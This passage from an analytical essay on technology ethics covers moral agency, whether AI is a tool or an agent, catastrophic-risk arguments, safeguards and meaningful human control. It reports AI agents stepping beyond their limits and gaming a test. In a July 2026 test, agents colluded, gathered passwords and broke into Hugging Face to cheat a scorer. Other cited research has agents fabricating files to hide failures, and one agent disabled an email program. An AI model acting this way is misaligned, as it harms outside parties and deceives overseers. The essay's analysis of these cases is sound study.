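2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving.
3. The internal state causes the outward behaviour.
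4. The behaviour has an effect on the world.
5. The effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed.

Johnson accepts that computers can meet all of these conditions except the first. For example, a change inside a hospital computer could make it send a signal that switches off a life-support machine, harming a patient. On her view, the computer would still not be a moral agent, because it has no mental states. Even if someone could describe it as having mental states, she argues, it would lack an intention to act, which can come only from an agent's freedom.

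But Johnson also thinks it is a mistake to treat the computer as morally irrelevant, like a natural object. A falling branch and a falling crane may injure someone in the same way, but people designed the crane for a purpose and put it where it was. She therefore calls computer systems *moral entities*. When a person acts with a computer, the designer's intentions, the workings of the machine and the user's intentions all contribute to the action, and she wants to evaluate all three. Considering the machine alone ignores the people and practices that give it a function, so she rejects any level of abstraction that leaves out designers and users in debates about moral agency.

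Johnson's argument against moral agency relies on a demanding idea of freedom that not everyone accepts. The philosopher Christian List (2025) argues that an AI system could be a genuine intentional agent if that were the best interpretation of its behaviour, and that some systems might in principle become moral agents. Even if List is right, computers that fall short of agency can still be moral entities, because that part of Johnson's view depends only on people designing and using them for purposes.

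| | Is technology morally neutral? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt | Yes | No |
| Winner | No, it can embody or require relations of power | His argument does not require it to be |
| Ihde | No, it changes what people experience | His argument does not require it to be |
| Verbeek | No, it helps to shape perception and action | Not on equal terms with people |
| Johnson | No, people build their purposes into it | Not a moral agent |
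| Latour | No, it alters what people do | Yes, in the sense that it makes a difference |

Only Latour counts a door closer as an agent. The others in the table who reject neutrality can still agree that it is a person who acts, so evidence that a device is not an agent doesn't support the neutrality thesis.

### The dispute over AI

The historian Yuval Noah Harari claimed on *The Daily Show* that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent". He called it the first technology that can make decisions and invent new ideas by itself, and warned that it could take power away from people. Margaryan (2025) rejects his description of AI as an agent in *AI is not an agent*, an essay published by the Oxford Internet Institute. She defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention, and can regulate and reflect on its own conduct. She says machines currently cannot do these things.

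Margaryan also objects to calling AI a collaborator, because she thinks collaboration requires parties of similar status. She would presumably dislike the "collaborator" level on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale, although they use the word only to describe a way of dividing up work.

Holtgrave (2025), in *An Agent or a Tool?*, takes a different route to a similar conclusion. He grants that people can describe AI as an agent, but asks what the description adds when a human agent is already involved. He imagines a painter who buys a robot that follows commands. It draws single lines well, but when she asks for a whole painting, the result is nothing like what she had in mind. Over time she learns to give it more detailed instructions and to predict what it will do. A visitor who sees the robot at work says the robot made the painting. The artist says she made it, using the robot as she might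 use a brush. Holtgrave agrees with her. He argues that if the visitor knew the robot as well as she does, he would blame any flaw in the picture on how she had used it. On this view, the visitor sees an agent only because he doesn't understand the device, like someone who burns his hair with a toaster and blames the toaster.

One objection is that nobody fully understands how current AI systems produce their outputs. Holtgrave replies that photographers can master a camera without knowing the physics inside it. Another objection is that an AI system may respond differently to the same instruction each time. He replies that an artist who deliberately leaves something to chance, by throwing dice for example, is still the only artist.

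These replies work well for image generators and chatbots, where a person typically gives an instruction, looks at the result and tries again. They are less convincing when the person leaves the system to work alone. Suppose the painter tells her robot to earn money from portraits and goes abroad for a month. The robot finds sitters, agrees prices and chooses the poses. She may know from experience that it usually makes a profit and rarely offends anyone, but she didn't choose a single sitter. Predicting the results is different from guiding each step. An employer may predict a trusted assistant's results just as well, and the assistant is obviously still an agent.

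Holtgrave would answer that the assistant is human, and that his argument concerns only weaker, nonhuman kinds of agency. But then his argument depends mostly on the assumption that a human agent makes a weaker one redundant, and little on the painter's practical knowledge.

Holtgrave also uses "tool" in a wide sense, taken from Martin Heidegger. On this account, a hammer is a tool because of its place among other things and purposes. Hammers are for driving nails, nails for joining boards and boards for making walls. AI can have a place like this too, as when a doctor uses it to make a diagnosis and uses the diagnosis to choose a treatment. He accepts that a labourer on a building site could be both a tool in this sense and an agent. Likewise, a driverless car that takes someone to work is both a tool in this sense and an autonomous machine.

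### What they disagree about

Some of this dispute is about how systems behave, including whether a system chooses intermediate goals without direction, whether it changes its plans when its actions have new effects, and how well an experienced user can predict it. People can answer these questions with logs and experiments, but the answers will differ between systems, and both Harari and Margaryan make claims about AI in general. A chatbot that answers a question and waits for the next one fits Margaryan's description fairly well. The same language model fits Harari's better when it is part of a system that books business trips.

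They also disagree about the meaning of "agent". If both watched the booking system compare forty flights and buy a ticket, they might agree about every event in the log. Harari could still say that the system was an agent because it made a decision, and Margaryan could say that it wasn't because it never reflected on what it was doing. More data about the flights wouldn't settle this. Margaryan's criteria are partly empirical, however, since researchers could test for something like forethought, and the word "currently" suggests that she would consider new evidence. Harari would need to say what he means by "decisions", because in a weak sense even a thermostat makes them.

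Their remaining disagreement is about how the labels affect accountability. Margaryan fears that calling machines agents shifts agency from individuals to the machines. She reports that, in the philosopher Thomas Fuchs's view, it shifts to the people who design and control them. Harari fears that people will lose power to AI, and thinking of it as a tool might make them slower to notice. Psychologists could test these predictions about how people respond to words. For example, they could give two groups the same accident report, with "tool" in one version and "agent" in the other, and ask who was at fault. The results would be useful to anyone writing a law or a press release, but they wouldn't show which word was accurate.

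Calling a machine a tool can also lead people to blame the wrong person. Holtgrave's visitor learns to attribute every flaw in the painting to the painter. That is fair if the robot works as advertised. But if the manufacturer knowingly sold a robot that ignored one command in ten, an investigator who assumed the painter had misused her tool would never question the manufacturer. Johnson's approach avoids this mistake because it requires the investigator to examine the designer, the machine and the user, regardless of who must pay under liability law.

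Margaryan's claim that AI is a tool is partly a recommendation, since she says that AI *should* remain firmly under human control. Companies that sell unattended agents may be ignoring her advice, but that doesn't show the advice is bad. Because of such products, "AI is a tool" doesn't yet reliably describe what companies sell, which is why some researchers have proposed building AI that stays a tool.

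### What the verdict licenses

If an investigator establishes that a device was working as a tool, she can conclude that a person was the agent and start looking for that person. She can also stop asking what the device was trying to achieve. She can't conclude that the device was safe, since an axe with a loose head is still a tool, or that it was unbiased. A search engine that listed one company's plumbers first would influence its users even though they placed every call themselves.

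Calling a device only a tool doesn't show that people could easily give it up. Crul (2023), in *The enduring tool metaphor in AI discourse*, describes the everyday picture of tools as obedient things that their owners can discard or switch off at will. He observes that companies that see AI this way focus on which tasks it suits and push other matters aside. Winner thought that people overlook the long-term effects of technologies partly because they regard them as things to pick up and put down. Margaryan insists that AI is a tool but warns that people may become too dependent on it.

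A car does only what its driver tells it to do, but she can still come to depend on it. If the shops in her town have moved to the ring road and the bus company has closed for lack of passengers, she can park the car each evening and walk away, but she will need it again in the morning.

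## Tracing the harm each kind can cause

A technology can cause harm slowly, as when a town becomes unable to manage without cars, or suddenly, as when a car kills someone. After a sudden harm, people want to know how it happened and where somebody could have prevented it. The answers depend partly on the kind of technology. Imagine three patients on a hospital ward who each die of a sedative overdose.

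In the first case, a nurse means to set a syringe pump to 1 milligram an hour and types 10. The harm starts with her slip and reaches the patient through the pump. If she had wanted the patient dead, it would have started with her intention and followed the same path. A pump that refused doses above a limit would have blocked that path.

In the second case, the nurse has taken a stimulant to get through a double shift. It keeps her awake but makes her overconfident, so she stops asking a colleague to check her doses. A limit on the pump might catch a wrong dose, but the drug affects every decision she makes that night, including those that don't involve the pump. It would be better to intervene before she takes the drug, or to have someone else check her work, since she may be the last to notice that her judgement has changed.

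In the third case, software adjusts the doses by itself to minimize the pain patients report. A deeply sedated patient reports no pain, so the software keeps raising the dose. Nobody at the bedside made a mistake, but someone could have given the software a better goal, capped the dose, or watched closely enough to switch it off in time.

### What tools add to a user

A tool has no goals of its own, but it lets a person do more damage, whether or not she means to. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to explode with a force of about 6 megatons, because they assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in it would contribute to the reaction. Both did, so the force was 15 megatons, and the scientists unintentionally poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat with the fallout.

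The philosopher Nick Bostrom cites this test as one of several near misses in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a drawn ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than good policy.

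His main example is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that before physicists investigated. If bombs had turned out to be easy to make, governments could hardly have kept the method secret or confiscated all the glass.

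The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. There is also no reliable mechanism for making states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

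Arithmetic shows why easy access matters so much. Suppose that one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon if she could make one, and that people decide independently.

| People able to make the weapon | Expected number who use it | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 100 | Practically 100% |

Nobody in the third row is any more malicious than in the first. The tool has only become easier to make.

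Bostrom concludes that only extremely effective preventive policing would give general protection against a weapon like this, and that such policing would require governments to monitor people very closely. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this claim is conditional on a sufficiently dangerous technology turning up, though readers often take Bostrom to be recommending such surveillance outright. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

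The conditional argument is hard to fault, but it doesn't show which technologies to worry about. Its condition is met only if a weapon is very destructive and very easy to make, and defences against it are lacking. Researchers can try to measure whether a given tool moves the world towards that point.

### Novices in a laboratory

Many people worry that chatbots could help amateurs make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this worry in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no lab experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, including YouTube. One group could also use the best language models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biological requests switched off.

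The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| Completed the core sequence | With AI | Without AI |
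|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

AI made no detectable difference to this measure, although almost everyone had expected it to. With only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

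The group with AI did better on other measures. Its members got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

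The novices seem to have struggled partly because they couldn't tell good advice from bad. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because a technique is easier to copy after watching someone do it.

The trial doesn't show what would happen with newer models, or with users who know enough biology to spot a wrong answer. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, did simplified versions of some tasks and never had to put the steps together, so completing the sequence is far short of making a weapon. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

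A 1.4-fold increase looks small compared with those in the table of hypothetical bomb-makers, where each row multiplies the number of capable people by at least a hundred. If an expected 0.1 people would have succeeded in some attack without AI, 0.14 would succeed with it. But this estimate includes only people who would have tried anyway. A chatbot might also encourage people to try who would otherwise have thought the project hopeless, and a trial that recruits participants and pays them by the hour can't measure that effect.

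Since the filters were off, the trial also did not test how well they would have stopped someone. The novices had plenty of information and still failed, mostly in the lab work, so restricting materials and equipment may protect people even when the information is available. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, so that individuals would not own the machines that make it.

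### Changing the person who acts

Restricting one tool doesn't help much against someone clever enough to find another. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a related point about cognitive enhancement in a 2008 article. They observe that it is easier to do harm than good. Anyone with a car could drive into a crowd, but few people ever get the chance to save as many lives. Scientific progress worsens this imbalance by putting more powerful means of destruction within reach of small groups, and cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress and let more people exploit it. A small minority of malicious people could cause a catastrophe, so they conclude that making people cleverer will increase the danger unless their moral character improves too. They call for research into *moral enhancement*, possibly by drugs or genetic means.

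The bioethicist John Harris replied that better thinking can itself lead to better behaviour. Racism, for instance, rests largely on false beliefs, which people can learn to see through. He also argued that humanity needs all the intelligence it can get against threats such as pandemics, and that an intervention that made people unable to do wrong would take away a valuable freedom.

Harris is probably right that some wrongdoing comes from poor reasoning. But Persson and Savulescu's argument requires only that a few people have destructive aims and reason well, since enhancement would make those people more effective. Harris's point about pandemics is stronger, because it raises the question of whether cleverer defenders would stay ahead of cleverer attackers. Neither side can settle that in general, because defenders who have a vaccine ready for one germ may have no protection against the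 next.

The proposed remedy, moral enhancement, may do little unless it reaches nearly everyone, including those least likely to volunteer for it. Suppose it halved the share of people who would use the imaginary bomb. If a million people could make one, the chance of at least one attack would fall from 63% to 39%. If 100 million could, the expected number of attackers would fall from 100 to 50, and an attack would still be practically certain. Nobody knows in advance how few attackers a future technology would require, and Bostrom, discussing ways to change people's preferences, suggests that halving this group might cut the overall risk by only 5% or 10%.

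Screening could do more when only a few people have the dangerous ability. That may be true of enhancement in its early years, when a clinic could screen its first patients much as a laboratory screens applicants for sensitive jobs. But the clinic has only one chance to screen each patient, because it can't easily take back what a patient has learned or invented while enhanced.

### Amplified people or artificial minds

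If greater intelligence is dangerous, it may matter whether people or machines have it. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge compared the two in his 1993 essay on the "technological singularity", the point at which greater-than-human intelligence would make the future unpredictable. He thought amplifying human intelligence with computers would probably be an easier route to that point than building an artificial mind, because people could start from something that already worked. But he didn't think it was obviously safer. Amplifying a few individuals might create a sinister elite, and humans have evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be gentler.

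In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who works on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that building an artificial mind would be easier than enhancing a human brain. He compared enhancing a brain to gradually turning a living bird into something with the size and speed of a Boeing 747, without killing it or making it very uncomfortable. Building the aeroplane from scratch is simpler. He also argued that all humans share the same basic mental design, while "artificial intelligence" covers a vastly larger range of possible minds. On that view, nobody can assume that an artificial mind will have anything like human motives, good or bad.

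Vinge's gentle machine is possible on Yudkowsky's view too, but someone would have to know how to pick it out from all the others. The dangers people pose are at least familiar. Most humans fear prison, want to be liked and care about their children, and legal systems rely on these motives. This is a reason to expect modestly enhanced people to be easier to live with than an unfamiliar machine of the same ability. It becomes less convincing with greater enhancement, because the threat of prison means little to someone who can outwit every police force.

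Today's AI systems fit neither account neatly. Language models are not enhanced people, but developers train them on human writing, so they are not minds built without reference to people either.

Most harm from augmentation will be less dramatic. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate 8,356 scenarios of what might go wrong when AI agents enter particular jobs. The risks fell mainly on the organisation when the agent did a task alone, through failed operations and lost money, but mainly on the worker when the agent supported one, including through loss of skill. (The paper calls this second arrangement "augmentation", although it includes looser forms of help than an extender.) Workers in ten occupations rated a sample of the scenarios as plausible, but that doesn't show how often such things happen. The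 pattern does match the difference between the paths, since an augmentation changes a person and so may harm her first.

### A purpose nobody intended

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), gave the classic warning about autonomous machines in the journal *Science* in 1960. If people use a machine that acts so fast and irrevocably that they can't intervene before it has finished, he wrote, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He compared such machines to the magic in old tales, which grants exactly what someone asks for.

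The danger Wiener described arises only when a machine's purpose differs from what people want and people cannot correct it in time. The sedation software would have done little harm if a nurse had been watching, and a machine that nobody can interrupt is harmless as long as its purpose is right.

Arthur Samuel, who had written a famous program that learned to play draughts, replied in print the same year. He argued that a machine isn't a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it appears to have are those of its programmers. *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* (Bruiger, 2018) makes a similar distinction between an AI system that is merely a tool, which reflects its programmers' values, and a truly autonomous one, which would have its own. Bruiger thinks no truly autonomous system exists yet.

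Even if they are right about machines' wills, Wiener's warning still applies. The sedation software has no will, and its only purpose came from a programmer, who wrote "reported pain" when she wanted "comfort". A mistaken instruction can kill someone even if the machine never rebels. In a small real example, one of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied got into a dispute about keeping something confidential. It had no means of deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program. The owner lost the use of the program, and the agent hadn't properly checked that the secret was gone.

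### Whether most goals lead to the same means

A stronger argument is that machines with very different goals would tend to seek the same means of achieving them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in 2008, and Bostrom later developed it. Money, computing power and access to other systems help with almost any goal. So does continuing to operate, because a machine can't finish its task once it is switched off. A machine could therefore have reasons to gather resources and avoid interruption even if nobody gave it those goals.

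A toy example illustrates the argument. Suppose a machine can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to rank highest under its goal, then in three cases out of four the machine does better by staying on. With 99 outcomes to choose from instead of three, staying on is better in 99 cases out of 100.

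However, developers don't pick goals at random. They might train a machine to rank stopping on request highest, and then the other outcomes wouldn't matter, however many there were. Resources also take time and effort to obtain. A system with an hour to book a flight has no use for a data centre, and trying to get one would use up the hour. The argument is therefore strongest for machines with open-ended or very difficult goals, plenty of time and the ability to make long plans. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied rarely took the initiative, though this may be partly because of faults in the software that should have let them act unprompted.

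Also, survival in the toy example is valuable only as a means to the machine's goal. If the machine can serve that goal better by stopping, the same reasoning implies that it should stop.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

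The agents were taking a test in which each had to break into a supplied piece of software through one particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and meant to keep them isolated from each other. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found one another in the process. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 later took part in the attack.

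The agents were apparently looking in Hugging Face's systems for clues about how an automated scorer worked, not trying to damage the company or, for the most part, to steal answers. They had already worked out how to produce the code that proved success, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the code in the wrong way. According to METR, OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the codes they already had.

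Each agent had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and nobody had permitted the agents to communicate or to attack an outside company. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They joined anyway, because the research into cheating seemed useful and they tended to help each other. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Some may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate whether this explained their behaviour.

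Both of Wiener's conditions were present. OpenAI wanted to learn how well the agents could exploit a flaw, while the agents pursued a passing score. People were also slow to interfere. A few days before the attack, heavy agent activity had broken one of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI paused some tests, fixed a weakness, erased the messages that agents had left there and started again. Within about a day, agents were communicating through the same kind of system. OpenAI's response to the breakdown was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. The attack faded when a large share of the agents stopped running for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Removing the impossible tasks might also have prevented it, since they led most of the agents to look for ways to cheat.

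The case gives mixed support to the argument about common means. The agents collected passwords, wider internet access and control over other systems, though no one had asked them to seek these things. But several gave up their chance of completing their own tasks, or risked ending their own runs, in experiments that could only help the others. One that believed it had already spoiled its score concluded that the sacrifice was rational. The argument predicts this behavior for agents that value continuing only as a means, and it counts against the popular picture of a machine that resists being switched off above all else. Still, a group whose members will sacrifice themselves may be harder to stop than a single agent that won't.

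Three researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The scale of the incident is better established than the motives of the agents that carried out the attack. The researchers did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, and legal responsibility for it is a separate matter.

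### Harms that belong to no single class

Each harm so far has had an identifiable last step, such as a wrong dose or a break-in. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who study the politics of AI, argued in 2019 that looking only for such steps misses some risks. They add *structural risks* to the usual categories of AI risk, misuse and accidents. Structural risks arise because a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives, which can lead to harm even if nobody misuses the technology and it works as its designers intended.

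One of their examples is nuclear deterrence. Two hostile countries may both refrain from attacking because each could still retaliate after being hit, for instance from submarines the other can't find. If one develops software that is very good at finding submarines, its rival has to fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack and may decide to strike first in a crisis. The software is a tool, and this danger arises even when careful people use it correctly. Training them better would only give the rival more reason to fear an attack.

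Besides weapons that are too easy to make, Bostrom's typology includes technologies that give a few powerful actors an incentive to do something devastating, and others that give a great many people an incentive to do something slightly harmful. To illustrate the last kind, he imagines an action that saves each person a small share of her income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would tempt half the world. If people became twice as unselfish, so that it took 2% to tempt that many, this would prevent disaster only if the saving was between 1% and 2%.

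He also suggests a way to tell structural harm from bad luck. Suppose the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had calculated a 1% chance that it would set fire to the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to find out for certain. They would presumably have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. If disaster had followed, the race would have been the cause. If they would have gone ahead even without a rival, because they thought the benefits were worth the risk, the cause would have been a misjudgement. Examining the bomb wouldn't reveal which had happened, so an investigator has to ask whether the people involved would still have gone ahead if they could have trusted each other to stop.

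Structural risk is a pressure that can push people into using tools, augmentations or autonomous machines more dangerously than they would like, so it is not a fourth class of technology. Trading firms might prefer to have a person check large orders, but a firm that waits for one will lose to rivals whose software doesn't. Students might prefer that nobody took drugs to concentrate, yet take them because the others do.

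This explanation can be overused. Almost any company can say that competition forced it to take a risk, but often it had a choice. The question about trust helps here too, because a company that would have taken the same risk without rivals can't blame competition for it.

When the pressure is real, though, acting only on the device may not achieve much. A hospital could ban the stimulant after the second death on its ward. If it still has too few nurses and gives the best jobs to those who will work double shifts, some nurses will find another way to stay awake.

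## Choosing safeguards for each kind

The hospital where three patients died of sedative overdoses could require a second nurse to sign for every dose. The second nurse would probably notice that her colleague had typed 10 instead of 1. She might miss the overconfident nurse's mistakes if she had taken the same stimulant to get through the same double shift. Her signature would not stop the software from changing the dose again after she left. A safeguard that works well for a tool can therefore give false reassurance about an augmentation or an autonomous machine.

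### Tools

For tools, safe design helps most with faults and slips. Licensing helps with lack of skill, but a driving examiner learns little about what a driver will want to do with her car in ten years. Limits on access are the main defence against malice. They are also the most burdensome safeguard because they restrict honest users too, so they make most sense when few honest people need the tool. Governments can therefore restrict plutonium far more easily than glass.

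Even a well-designed limit can fail if people override it too often. Some patients need unusually large doses, so the makers of a syringe pump may let nurses override its dose limit. If the limit is so low that nurses override it several times a shift, they will soon do so without thinking. A higher limit that they rarely reach may protect patients better.

### Augmentation

Someone with an augmentation needs protection from the people who make and maintain it. Consent is harder to get right than for an ordinary operation because the maker can keep changing the device afterwards. Suppose the paralysed woman with the speech interface agreed to an implant that decodes the words she tries to say. A year later, an update adds the language model that finishes her sentences, which her original consent didn't cover. Hernández-Orallo and Vold recommend that certifiers examine what happens when an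 extender changes or stops working, as well as how it performs in normal use.

Security and privacy also matter more when the device is this close to a person's thinking. An intruder could make the synthesiser say things she never meant, and a company that stored the recordings might learn which words she had started to say and then decided against. Hernández-Orallo and Vold want privacy to cover every part of an extended mind, and the user to own whatever she creates with the device.

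They also recommend that developers make extenders removable without disabling the user. Developers can't meet this standard literally for a woman who couldn't speak before she had the implant. A more realistic standard is that, in the removal test, she may lose the device's whole benefit but should end up no worse off than if she had never had it.

Even the weaker standard is hard to meet if the maker disappears. In 2022, the magazine IEEE Spectrum reported on people with retinal implants made by Second Sight, an American company that had run short of money and stopped supporting the devices. The patients could no longer count on repairs, and a failed implant can complicate a medical scan. Their consent forms and the original safety tests didn't help, because they covered a working device that its maker still supported. A regulator could instead require makers to set aside money for future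 support, or to publish enough technical detail for another company to take over. A regulator who classified the implant as an ordinary product probably wouldn't think of these requirements, since companies often discontinue unprofitable products.

UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It calls for the protection of mental privacy and freedom of thought, advises against non-medical use in children, and warns against employers using neurotechnology to monitor their staff. It covers technology that interacts with the nervous system, which is a narrower category than augmentation. The translator who depends on her software falls outside it, but she needs some of the same protection, particularly against the software being suddenly withdrawn.

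### Autonomous machines

Nobody checks each step an autonomous machine takes, so its owner should limit what it can do. A booking system whose payment card is capped at the price of one trip can't empty a bank account. This safeguard is attractive because the owner doesn't have to predict the machine's mistakes.

Somebody still has to monitor what the agent does within those limits, and its own reports are not enough. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files. They recommend comparing an agent's summaries with the raw logs of its actions.

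The machine also needs a safe way to stop, since a driverless car that stops dead in the fast lane may cause the crash its passenger was trying to avoid. The person in charge must have time to notice a problem, understand it and stop the machine before the harm becomes irreversible.

A gun that defends a warship against missiles may have to fire before an officer can approve the shot. A missile that travels at 300 metres a second and appears 6 kilometres away will arrive in 20 seconds. If the gun needs 5 seconds to destroy it, the officer has 15 seconds to approve the shot. If she takes 10 seconds to examine the radar track and 8 to decide, she will be too late. Requiring her approval would either leave the ship undefended or lead her to approve every shot. If people are to control this gun, they must do much of the work of controlling it before the missile appears.

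### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and diplomats often say that autonomous weapons must stay under *meaningful human control*. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) observed that policymakers and engineers lacked a detailed theory of what this meant. Having a human in the loop isn't enough, since that person's job might be to press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

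Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In this theory, people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic man may see that he ought to go outside to help someone and still be unable to. His decision-making doesn't respond well enough to reasons, so he isn't fully responsible for staying indoors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to processes that include machines as well as people, which gives them two conditions.

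The first is *tracking*, which requires the system's behaviour to change when the morally relevant facts or people's relevant moral reasons change. They take the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which someone knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. They illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

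The gun could make the same kind of mistake. If it fired at anything small, fast and low, it could shoot down every target in exercises, but it would also shoot at a damaged friendly jet coming home just above the waves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say something similar happened in the Falklands War, when a British Goalkeeper gun classified an Argentine missile as friendly because allies used the same type. This account is doubtful, because the Royal Navy seems to have acquired Goalkeeper only after that war, but it illustrates the difference between tracking "friendly" and tracking "of a type that friends use".

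The gun must also respond to changes in its users' reasons. If the captain learns that a rescue helicopter will approach from the east at noon, she needs a way to stop the gun from firing in that direction.

The second condition, *tracing*, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold her responsible. Philosophers use tracing to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash even though he couldn't control the car at the time, since he was in control earlier, when he chose to drink. Similarly, nobody can intervene in the last seconds before the gun fires, but the captain was in control when she switched it on, provided she understood how it would behave. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think users have a duty to check that a system will let them act as they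 should, and designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

| Version of the gun | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| It reliably distinguishes hostile missiles from other aircraft, and the captain knows its limits and decides when to switch it on | Met | Met |
| It fires at anything fast and low, and the captain knows this but uses it near an airport | Not met | Met |
| It reliably distinguishes hostile missiles, but nobody on the ship or at the manufacturer understands how or when it might fail | Met | Not met |
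| It fires at anything fast and low once an officer presses a button, which she does whenever a light comes on, and nobody understands what triggers the light | Not met | Not met |

Only the last gun needs a person's approval for every shot, yet it fails both conditions. The second gun could pass both if the captain used it only in empty ocean, where anything fast and low is almost certainly a missile. The gun would be as crude as before, but the captain and the gun together would respond to the right facts.

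Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can meet their conditions and still serve a bad cause, and that people who disagree about which moral reasons are relevant will disagree about whether a weapon tracks them. A more practical difficulty is that an inspector might need months of trials to find out which reasons a weapon tracks, while she can see at once whether it has an approval button. This may be one reason people keep returning to the idea of a human in the loop.

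Some writers insist on a human decision shortly before each attack. This rule would make the ship's gun nearly useless, but a weapon that hunts for people over several hours leaves plenty of time for such a decision. For that kind of weapon, it seems reasonable to require the decision in addition to tracking and tracing.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Most autonomous weapons need a special review by senior officials, though the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against attacks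 that leave little time to respond.

International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties decide by consensus. Its group of experts has used a similar definition in its *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), which describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A weapon that does only some of these things may fall outside the definition. For example, if an analyst gives a drone a photograph of a man and the drone finds and kills him, its owner might say that the analyst identified the target. Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, reports that delegations spent part of a September 2025 session on wording about these critical functions.

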